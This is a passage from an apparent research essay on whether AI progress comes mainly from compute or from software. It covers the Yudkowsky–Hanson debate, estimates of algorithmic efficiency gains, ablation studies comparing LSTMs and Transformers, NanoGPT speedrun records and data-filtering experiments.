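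He sees no sign that improvements became harder to find. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He expects engineers to have an easier time than evolution because they can aim at a design whose intermediate stages are useless, such as a freely rotating wheel, which evolution has almost never produced. If he is right, AI systems that search blindly could still find new ways of thinking, and systems with some foresight should find them sooner.

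Yudkowsky raises the objection to his own argument that people reached the Moon partly because language lets knowledge accumulate across many people and centuries, and that learning to share knowledge may be a gain a species makes only once. He replies that humans may be barely past the threshold of sharing knowledge, since AI systems could copy whole skills directly from one to another. He also concedes that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with some adjustments, which a sceptic could cite as evidence for scale.

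Hanson had already disputed this use of evolution in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Sotala, in *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, quotes him asking for evidence of a dense sequence of powerful architectural insights in AI, and asking whether natural selection had "stumbled across such things". Hanson mostly saw variations on a few recycled concepts in AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that research on human uniqueness traces culture and language to several modest improvements in the brain, without clear differences in architecture. He added that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

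The two men agree about much of the anatomy but disagree about whether modest changes made individuals far more intelligent or mainly let them learn from one another. If Hanson is right, the step from ape to human is a poor guide to self-improving AI, because language models already learn from the knowledge people have accumulated in writing.

Yudkowsky's main lesson from evolution was that intelligence had improved without exponential increases in computing power, and he thought software had always mattered more than hardware in AI too. But deep learning's progress has come with exponential increases in computing power. Developers have been raising the training compute of frontier language models more than fourfold every year, while brains took some five million years to grow about fourfold.

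## How much progress remains after compute is counted

Researchers can't measure software progress directly, so they estimate how much of AI's improvement the growth in training compute can explain and attribute the rest to better software. Economists estimate productivity in the same way. If a country's output grows by 3% a year, and extra workers and machines account for 2 percentage points of that, they call the remaining point productivity growth, whatever its cause. This remainder, called the residual, also includes any errors in the other figures. If a developer used three times as much compute as outsiders think, its software looks three times better than it is.

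### The falling cost of a fixed result

One way to measure the progress that added compute doesn't explain is to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet, which put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images, and then trained later networks until each did as well. The compute required fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7x a year. The most efficient network, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass.

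This number depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. When Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate of the later networks fall smoothly instead of in steps, the measured gain often rose by a factor of two to four. The result also depends on whether one counts operations or dollars. They measured a tenfold fall in the operations needed to match the accuracy of a later network, ResNet-50, while entrants to a public contest cut the dollar cost 184-fold. The dollar figure also reflects cheaper chips and less idle time.

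### One formula for many models

The alternative is to fit a single formula to many models of different sizes and dates. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for more than a hundred image models in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022). They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5x a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting standard collections of text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, with one term for parameters ($N$) and one for data ($D$), and let each parameter and each token become more useful every year:

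$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is time in years, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which software improves the use of parameters and data. If $b$ is 0.7, one token is as useful for training as two tokens were a year earlier, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate $a + b$ even if developers train models of the same size on the same amount of text.

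"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. This estimate uses the paper's preferred version of the formula, one of about 90 it tested. The ten versions that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, and the fast end of that range is more than 250x a year. After an update to the data, Epoch AI now gives the interval as 1.5x to 64x a year.

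Ho and colleagues also split the improvement in performance between larger inputs and better methods. They used Shapley values because inputs and methods interact. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Suppose compute alone would improve a score by 40 points, methods alone by 10, and both together by 60. Compute adds 40 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 45 points, and methods get the remaining 15.

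On this measure, scaling up models and data produced 60–95% of the gains and algorithms 5–40%, depending on which two models one compares. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only about 5% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-2 a year later. The estimated rate of software progress was no slower after 2018, but budgets grew faster, so the smaller share does not clearly show that new ideas were becoming scarcer. In vision, Erdil and Besiroglu had attributed 25–70% of the gains to algorithms.

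### Estimates for recent models

Text prediction scores are a poor guide to what a modern chatbot can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 2.65.

Three generations of Meta's Llama models provide an estimate of how much capability extra compute adds when nothing else changes, because Meta trained several sizes by the same recipe within each generation. On average, multiplying compute by $e$ (about 2.7) added 0.168 units of capability. Frontier models were improving by 0.297 units a year beyond what their compute explained. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and $e^{1.77}$ is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

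This figure depends heavily on the Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The paper puts the range across the three at 1x to 50x, while Epoch AI's later summary gives 2x to 50x.

As a check, Ho and colleagues tracked how quickly the compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability on this scale fell. The median was 10x a year, but estimates ranged from 2x to 400x, and two neighbouring levels gave 3x and 400x. A single pair of models released close together can produce an extreme estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly, that fivefold saving would be a gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

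Epoch AI lists two other estimates from 2025. Aaron Scher, who tracked fixed levels of capability, got a median of 16x a year and settled on 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used a statistical model and got 3x, with a range of 2x to 40x.

Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess is a gain of 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says this guess could easily change. He also cites a comparison that is easier to check than the regressions. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the exam-style benchmark MMLU. He estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year from that comparison.

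### Dividing the credit on a logarithmic scale

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and software progress is 3x, effective compute grows 15-fold (5 × 3). To divide a product into shares we can take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Compute's share of the growth is then

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5 + \ln 3} = \frac{1.61}{1.61 + 1.10} \approx 59\%$$

Compute's share falls to 41% if software progress is 10x a year and rises to 80% if it is 1.5x. Compute and software contribute equally if software progress is also 5x a year, a value that every interval in the table includes.

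| Estimate for language models | Software progress per year | Interval | Compute's share if compute grows 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), updated data | 3x | 1.5x–64x | 59% (28–80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3x | 2x–40x | 59% (30–70%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 2x–50x | 47% (29–70%) |
| Scher (2025) | 20x | 2x–200x | 35% (23–70%) |
| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | 10x | 2x–50x | 41% (29–70%) |

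People who credit most of the progress to compute and people who credit it to software can each cite a published estimate. The sceptics' claim about inputs holds only if software progress is well below 5x a year, and the evidence neither establishes that nor rules it out.

The logarithmic split makes sense only if each doubling of effective compute adds about the same amount of capability. That seems roughly true on the 2025 capability scale. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that about 0.3 units of that would have come with no growth in compute, again close to half.

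Over longer periods, the split relies on a software gain that nobody has observed. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues calculate that from 2014 to 2023 compute grew about a million-fold and software added a factor of 22,000, which makes compute's share 58%. They got the 22,000 by compounding a yearly rate. They found no saving of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, and they caution that their results don't show that modern methods could shrink a large model that much.

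### Developers with better methods

The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens if this is false. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes only the data, so the fit attributes both effects to data. It therefore overstates how much growth in data contributed to improvement over the years and underestimates software progress.

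The estimate is instead too high if developers with better methods use less data because they can already beat their rivals without it. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods tended to come with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to come with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). The size of the error depends on how much methods differ between developers, which he had to assume.

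If the richest laboratories also have the best methods, software has improved faster than the 2024 estimate implies. Whitfill suspects that software has improved more slowly than that estimate implies, because the 2024 fit gives a data exponent $\beta$ of about 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed give about 0.37 (on a reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' results, which originally gave 0.28). The estimated rate of progress is a yearly improvement divided by $\beta$, so if $\beta$ is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high.

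This correction would be drastic because it applies to the growth rate: 3x a year would become about 1.13x, and compute's share would rise from 59% to 93%. Whitfill calls it very much a first-pass argument, and there is good reason to think it goes too far. Ho and colleagues left irreducible loss out of their main formula. Total loss falls more slowly in percentage terms than excess loss does, so a fit to total loss gives a small exponent even without selection bias. Kaplan and colleagues made the same simplification and also found small exponents. But the simplification shrinks the yearly improvement in the same proportion as the exponent, so the ratio of the two stays about the same. Ho and colleagues report that including irreducible loss did not change their doubling times in practice.

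The 2025 paper avoids part of the problem by comparing models that share a recipe. When Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of compute from all their models at once, that effect looked larger, and their estimate of software progress fell from 6x to 2.7x a year. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the pooled estimate attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

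### What the compute figures leave out

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so researchers rely on outside estimates or work without compute data. The sixfold figure therefore depends on three families of Llama models, each with four models.

Figures for post-training are even scarcer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from this stage. Benchmark scores reflect post-training, but most compute figures leave out the compute it uses, so extra post-training compute can look like better software. This makes it especially hard to tell how much of the efficiency gain from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, comes from software rather than compute.

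Distillation causes a similar error. A distilled model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Leaving out the compute used to train BERT makes this look like a gain of more than thirtyfold. Ho and colleagues removed the models they knew to be distilled, and restoring them only changed the estimate from 6x to 5x. They could not remove distilled models that developers had not disclosed as such.

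Developers may also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements and once from benchmarks they don't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so this is weak evidence of a small effect. This comparison can't detect training that raises scores on all kinds of benchmarks without improving performance in ordinary use.

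### Catching up and moving ahead

Once one developer has reached a level of performance, others know it's possible, can often train on the leader's outputs, and can afford many attempts because each one is cheap. The cost of matching that performance may therefore fall much faster than leading developers improve their own methods. This difference matters for self-improving AI, which would have to go beyond the best existing systems.

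In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer. The effect of the release period represents methods that all developers share. The effect of the developer is the "secret sauce", which can include private datasets and larger teacher models as well as better algorithms.

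Below the frontier, the least compute that any major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling it, so part of the saving is compute that the figures leave out.

Developers also differed widely. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as much. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were about 40 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The formula has only one number per developer, so it misses this large variation within companies, and it explains only about half of the differences in scores overall.

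Shared methods improved 7.5-fold between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024. That is about 3.5x a year, in line with the lower estimates in the table. But the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, so the improvement was not steady.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best score in their data rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B in 2023 to 85% for GPT-4.5 in 2025, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, the score rose by 2.5. Extra compute would have added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted, which subtracted 1.3. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute, and that frontier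 progress may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly.

This is the best recent evidence for the sceptics' claim about inputs, but both compute estimates behind the 5,000-fold increase are doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. For closed models the study used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and its figure for GPT-4.5, about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, is eight times the largest run that Epoch AI lists. If that figure is too high, it would make GPT-4.5 look inefficient for its size, as it does in this study. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates, and compute was still the main source of frontier gains.

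A bigger problem is that the comparison starts with Llama 2, which was not the most capable model of its time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. The comparison therefore counts the gap between Meta's open model and the frontier as growth in compute. At fivefold a year, frontier compute would have grown about 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. With a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, compute's share would be 56%, not 80–90%.

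Even the 7.5 figure is uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their formula only to the larger models of major developers, which are closest to the frontier, extra compute raised scores much less. The coefficients from that fit imply that shared methods improved about 50-fold, and compute's share drops to 39%. That fit used only 61 models, so its result is imprecise. They also left out ten reasoning models because they lacked figures for the compute those models use while answering. With these included, compute remained the largest source of frontier progress, but by a smaller margin.

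## Whether the remainder is many ideas or a few that need scale

The estimates of software progress give a total but don't break it down by source. A 22,000-fold gain over a decade could be the product of hundreds of small improvements, or of one or two large ones whose benefit grew as developers bought more compute. In the second case, much of the progress credited to software would not have appeared if budgets had stayed flat.

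To find out which account is right, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the improvements in a modern language model one at a time with older versions. They then trained old and new designs at many sizes to see whether the gap between them changed with size.

### Small changes in a small Transformer

The first experiments used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. For each ablation, the team put back an older component, tried several learning rates and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because it was the lowest that every variant reached.

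The largest efficiency gain, 87%, came from normalizing the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it. The optimizer AdamW gave a 67% gain over plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 44%, and a newer nonlinear function gave 17%. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5%.

These gains overlap, so testing changes one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. The separate gains from four of the post-2017 changes multiply to 3.55x, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, the resulting "retro" Transformer was only 1.33x less efficient. The separate gains between an LSTM and the modern Transformer, including the change of architecture, multiply to 21.7x, but the measured difference was 7.9x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse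 than in a Model T because the rest of the car suits a different engine.

The overlap may be smaller than these figures imply. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, while the individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9. Either way, everything the team tested adds up to less than tenfold at this scale. They then included rough estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (2x), better data (3x) and better rules for splitting text into tokens (1.6x), which brought the total to about 76x. That is 290 times smaller than the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated.

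### A gap that widens with compute

For the second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and retro Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted a scaling law to the best results.

The LSTM fell further behind as compute grew, as the different slopes imply. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the two lines to the compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gap of about 77 times. Ho and colleagues had attributed a similar gain, 60 times, to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

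We can see how fast the gap grows by setting the two excess losses equal. To match a Transformer that used compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $C^{\alpha_T/\alpha_L}$, where $\alpha_T$ and $\alpha_L$ are the two slopes. The Transformer's gain is that amount divided by $C$:

$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1}, \qquad \frac{0.093}{0.067} - 1 \approx 0.39$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore more than doubles the gain, with no further change to the Transformer.

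The retro Transformer's slope was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the four post-2017 changes as scale-invariant. Taken literally, the difference would nearly double the gain from those changes between $10^{16}$ FLOP and the compute of 2023. But the gain at $10^{16}$ FLOP is so small that doubling it adds little to the total.

A University of Chicago team had proposed in 2025, on less direct evidence, that the most important advances depend on compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarises the work, which Josephson did with Jack Sanderson and others. They tested several changes on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Layer normalization, the newer position encoding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5x gain. From published results, they put the Transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale. They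 also estimated that compute-dependent advances produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Because they ran experiments at only one size, they relied on the literature to decide which advances depend on compute.

Josephson defines a compute-dependent advance as one that helps little, or even hurts, when compute is scarce. The Transformer doesn't fit this definition well, since in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments it was already six to eight times more efficient than an LSTM in models of a few million parameters. A small experiment could show that the Transformer was better, although researchers needed a lot of compute to get its full benefit.

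### A mistake that grew more expensive

The other gain that increases with compute is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues'. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this one instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss is correct, then inserted the model sizes and amounts of data that the older advice recommends. Under that advice, parameters grow as $C^{0.73}$ and data only as $C^{0.27}$, so the excess loss is

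$$\frac{28{,}738}{C^{0.248}} + \frac{20.3}{C^{0.076}}$$

The parameter term, on the left, shrinks faster than the data term, which therefore makes up most of the excess loss at large budgets. With the best division of compute, the excess loss would fall as roughly $C^{-0.154}$, about twice as steeply as the data term.

At around $10^{19}$ FLOP, the two recipes required almost the same amount of compute. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a developer who followed the older recipe needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed the newer one, and at $10^{24}$ FLOP the formula gives about 18 times as much. Nobody knows how closely most developers followed the older recipe, so these figures may overstate how much compute the correction saved in practice.

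In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it cost little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs.

### The total at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues combined these gains at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their trend value for notable models in 2023. This is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's training compute, so it represents a typical published model of that year rather than the largest.

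| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by the older advice | 352x | 72% |
| Older to newer advice on size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes, mostly an assumed 2x for mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The first two changes multiply to 1,309x and make up 88% of the total. The split between them is less meaningful than the product because the experiments compared LSTMs with Transformers that already had a good balance of model size and data. The team then divided the extrapolated gain by 3.7 to find what a badly balanced Transformer would have gained. The correction to the scaling law therefore only removes an imbalance that the LSTM baseline did not have.

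With a budget of $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20x. On a logarithmic scale, that is 37% of the gain at 2023 compute, and the other 63% depends on larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a decade of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would have provided a larger gain of 32x.

Commentary based on an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2025 compute levels, gives different numbers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), for example, gives a total of 21,400x, or 155x if compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP.

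These results don't fully support either side. One new architecture accounts for nearly three-quarters of the logarithmic gain, and without it, developers would have needed hundreds of times more compute to do as well. But most of that advantage appeared only because developers kept buying more chips.

### Progress relative to what

If the value of an old idea can grow, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method a researcher compares against. Suppose a developer trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, changing only the compute, which grows about fourfold a year. The efficiency gain of these models rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at 2x against ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate by that measure is zero.

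This affects how we should read the yearly rates from the previous section. Training compute grew steadily over the years that Ho and colleagues (2024) studied, so their formula can count the rising value of the Transformer as new improvements. Gains over LSTMs could keep growing exponentially for another decade even if developers learned nothing that improved on the models they already had.

Forethought describes the alternative as pools of ideas, each worth exploring only once compute reaches a certain level. If this is right, past progress at fixed compute is a poor guide to how many useful ideas remain at scales researchers have not reached. There could be more or fewer than that progress suggests.

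### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The 352x figure is extrapolated far beyond what Gundlach and colleagues measured. Their largest Transformer used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, and the total for 2023 depends on extending the lines to roughly 65,000 times that compute.

Small errors in the slopes become large errors over that distance. The team varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The growing gains accounted for most of it throughout, so the conclusion that a few changes produced most of the gain is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

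Their 3,360x is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000x. Better data, tokenizers or a long tail of small improvements could explain the difference, but so could an error in the slopes, since 22,000 falls within the range. Because that range is so wide, the rough agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that either is right.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough hyperparameter search at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. Their LSTMs had a single layer at all sizes, while the Transformers became deeper as they grew. A two-layer LSTM did worse in a test of small networks, but that result may not hold for larger ones. Each LSTM update also traced errors back through only 32 tokens, a setting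 from a 2017 study, although the passages were 128 tokens long.

The short passages probably helped the LSTMs, however, because LSTMs do worse than Transformers mainly on later tokens. The gap could be wider with passages of several thousand tokens, as in commercial models.

Other studies disagree about whether architecture changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study of speech in which Transformers improved more steeply than LSTMs, and two studies that found little difference between architectures. Slopes also vary with the data and tokenizer. The gap between Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.154 and the modern Transformer's 0.093 is more than twice the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM. The comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM is still valid because both trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, but the slopes are uncertain at other scales and on other data.

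### Mixture-of-experts

Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much of the gain depends on scale. They did not test mixture-of-experts models because these are hard to train at small sizes. Such models replace some large layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so a developer can add parameters without adding much arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues instead surveyed several studies and used a constant gain of 2x, which would miss any increase in the gain with scale.

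Forethought points to two studies that both found that the gain keeps growing with compute. They can't both be right about its size, since one estimated 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other estimated 20x at $10^{20}$, a hundredth of the compute.

If we replace the assumed 2x with 7x, the total at 2023 compute rises from 3,360x to about 11,800x, which closes most of the gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate. Scale-dependent changes then make up about 97% of the total. But better ways of scaling these designs have appeared since 2023, so some of the 7x may have come later. If the gain grows with scale, measured progress in the comparison with ordinary Transformers would also no longer be zero.

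### A 700-fold improvement without larger models

The evidence that looks strongest against this account comes from retraining GPT-2. The model's size is fixed, so gains that need larger models can't contribute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states in a footnote that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5x a year, far more than the ablations suggest for a small model.

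The footnote cites no source, but the source is probably an analysis by Parker Whitfill, a co-author of that paper. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, mentions the analysis in a note on AI agents (METR, 2026) and says Whitfill estimated a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware. This estimate excludes gains from faster chips but includes gains from using the same chips more efficiently, for example with 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention.

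METR reports that in Whitfill's analysis the number of operations fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a reduction of 27x to 41x. The remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26 must come from doing more operations per second. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed for a given capability, so by their definition it improved by about 40x at most.

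Even the gain in speed is partly due to hardware. Chips do 16-bit arithmetic quickly because their designers built circuits for it. Code that uses only 32-bit numbers leaves most of those circuits idle, so running the old program on a new chip makes the old method look especially slow.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach tried to separate these effects, starting from prices. OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Gundlach estimates that hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation and that Karpathy used about a third as many operations. That leaves a cost reduction of a little over twofold to be explained by better use of the chips, though Gundlach warns that the prices and training details could be off by a factor of four.

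METR cites Whitfill's 707x alongside a figure of about 75x from Gundlach. The 75x appears to be the fall from $50,000 to $672. If so, it includes the effect of cheaper hardware and stops in 2024, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), said that he could match GPT-2 for about $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold cut in cost. This number is similar in size to the previous two but measures something different. His target was an average score on 22 tests, not the training loss, and he used better data as well as cheaper hardware.

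| Claim | What fell | Factor | Cheaper hardware included? | Better data included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, as METR reports | Training time on the same chips, 2019–2026 | 707x | No, but newer chip features help | Not stated |
| Gundlach | Cost of training, 2019–2024 | About 75x | Yes | Yes |
| Karpathy | Cost of matching GPT-2's test scores, 2019–2026 | 600x | Yes | Yes |

### What the speed records consist of

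Much of the evidence on GPT-2 comes from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds, a factor of 31. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that the record was down to 81.2 seconds by May 2026.

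The 31x gain seems to come from many small ideas. METR's note sorts the records by originality, with help from an AI system. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a schedule, produced about 21x of the 31x. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or libraries contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3x, and ideas that began in the contest 1.6x. One of the ideas from the contest, the optimizer Muon, was later used to train large commercial models.

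Most of the early records came from applying research that was already published, so the 31x reflects discoveries made over more than two years. Gundlach spreads the fall in operations over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6x a year. He gets almost the same rate for a budget of $10^{18}$ FLOP from an earlier version of his team's paper. The agreement supports the view that progress at a fixed small scale is slow, well below the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated across models of growing size.

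However, the two methods agree less well over the same years. Between 2019 and 2023, after the Transformer had arrived, the ablations predict a gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77x. Gundlach suspects that contestants tuned their programs too closely to the benchmark, but he also thinks his team probably missed some improvements. His figures show gains almost as large for a 1.5-billion-parameter model as for the small one, so not all of the contest's tricks are specific to one model size. Crediting only a few ideas therefore seems to leave out some real progress from many minor ones.

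New records also take a lot of work. djdumpling and two classmates ran dozens of failed experiments before they cut the time by 0.6 seconds. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

In a broader survey, Byrnes reaches a view close to that of Gundlach and colleagues. He credits the Transformer with a very large gain and guesses that other improvements to the learning algorithm have added less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats better use of chips separately because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, which limits the possible gain.

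He also warns about counting such work twice. Suppose a developer keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more, and the figure falls to 40% because so many chips are hard to connect. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. The developer might report a 1.5x algorithmic improvement, but an outsider sees only a larger cluster running as efficiently as before. If the outsider multiplies the reported improvement by the growth in compute, the engineers' work counts twice. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates much faster progress, about 4x a year.

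As a check, Byrnes divided Karpathy's 600x into factors that fit his account: 6x for cheaper hardware, 5x for better learning algorithms, 2.5x for better use of chips and 8x for better data. These are guesses that he says he did not check in detail. If hardware instead became about ten times cheaper, as Gundlach estimates, only 60x would remain for everything else.

Byrnes's estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* leaves out post-training methods such as training on human feedback, which Byrnes called important but hard to express as efficiency. A commenter objected that these methods let a much smaller model match a larger one trained without them, which is what a compute-equivalent gain measures. Gundlach and colleagues also leave these methods out, so their results concern how efficiently models learn to predict text. A few ideas could account for most of the gains in that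 efficiency while many others improved what people can do with the models.

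## How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and assumed that better data had contributed a factor of 3. Other researchers have measured that contribution by changing the text and keeping the model the same.

### From web pages to training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 experiments on turning the archive into a good training set. At each model size, they kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the text. They scored the trained models on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

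Extraction pulls the readable text out of a page's code. Replacing the archive's own extracted text with a better program's output raised the score from 20.7 to 24.1. Deduplication then removes repeated pages so models don't use compute memorising them.

For filtering, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell good text from random web pages, scored every page with it and kept the top 10%. The results depended heavily on the examples of good text. The model trained on the filtered pages scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The classifier used only words and pairs of words, yet it beat a method that used a language model to judge each page. Human ratings of quality were little help.

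Developers also mix web text with sources such as Wikipedia, books and code. Adding these sources improved the weaker web collections but lowered the score of Li and colleagues' best collection from 31.1 to 29.9.

Li and colleagues' final model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of better data, because Meta trained its small model on 15 trillion tokens, far beyond the point where extra text helps much. A fairer test compared two models of the same size, each trained on 280 billion tokens. The model trained on Li and colleagues' text scored 51%, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered collection, scored 37%.

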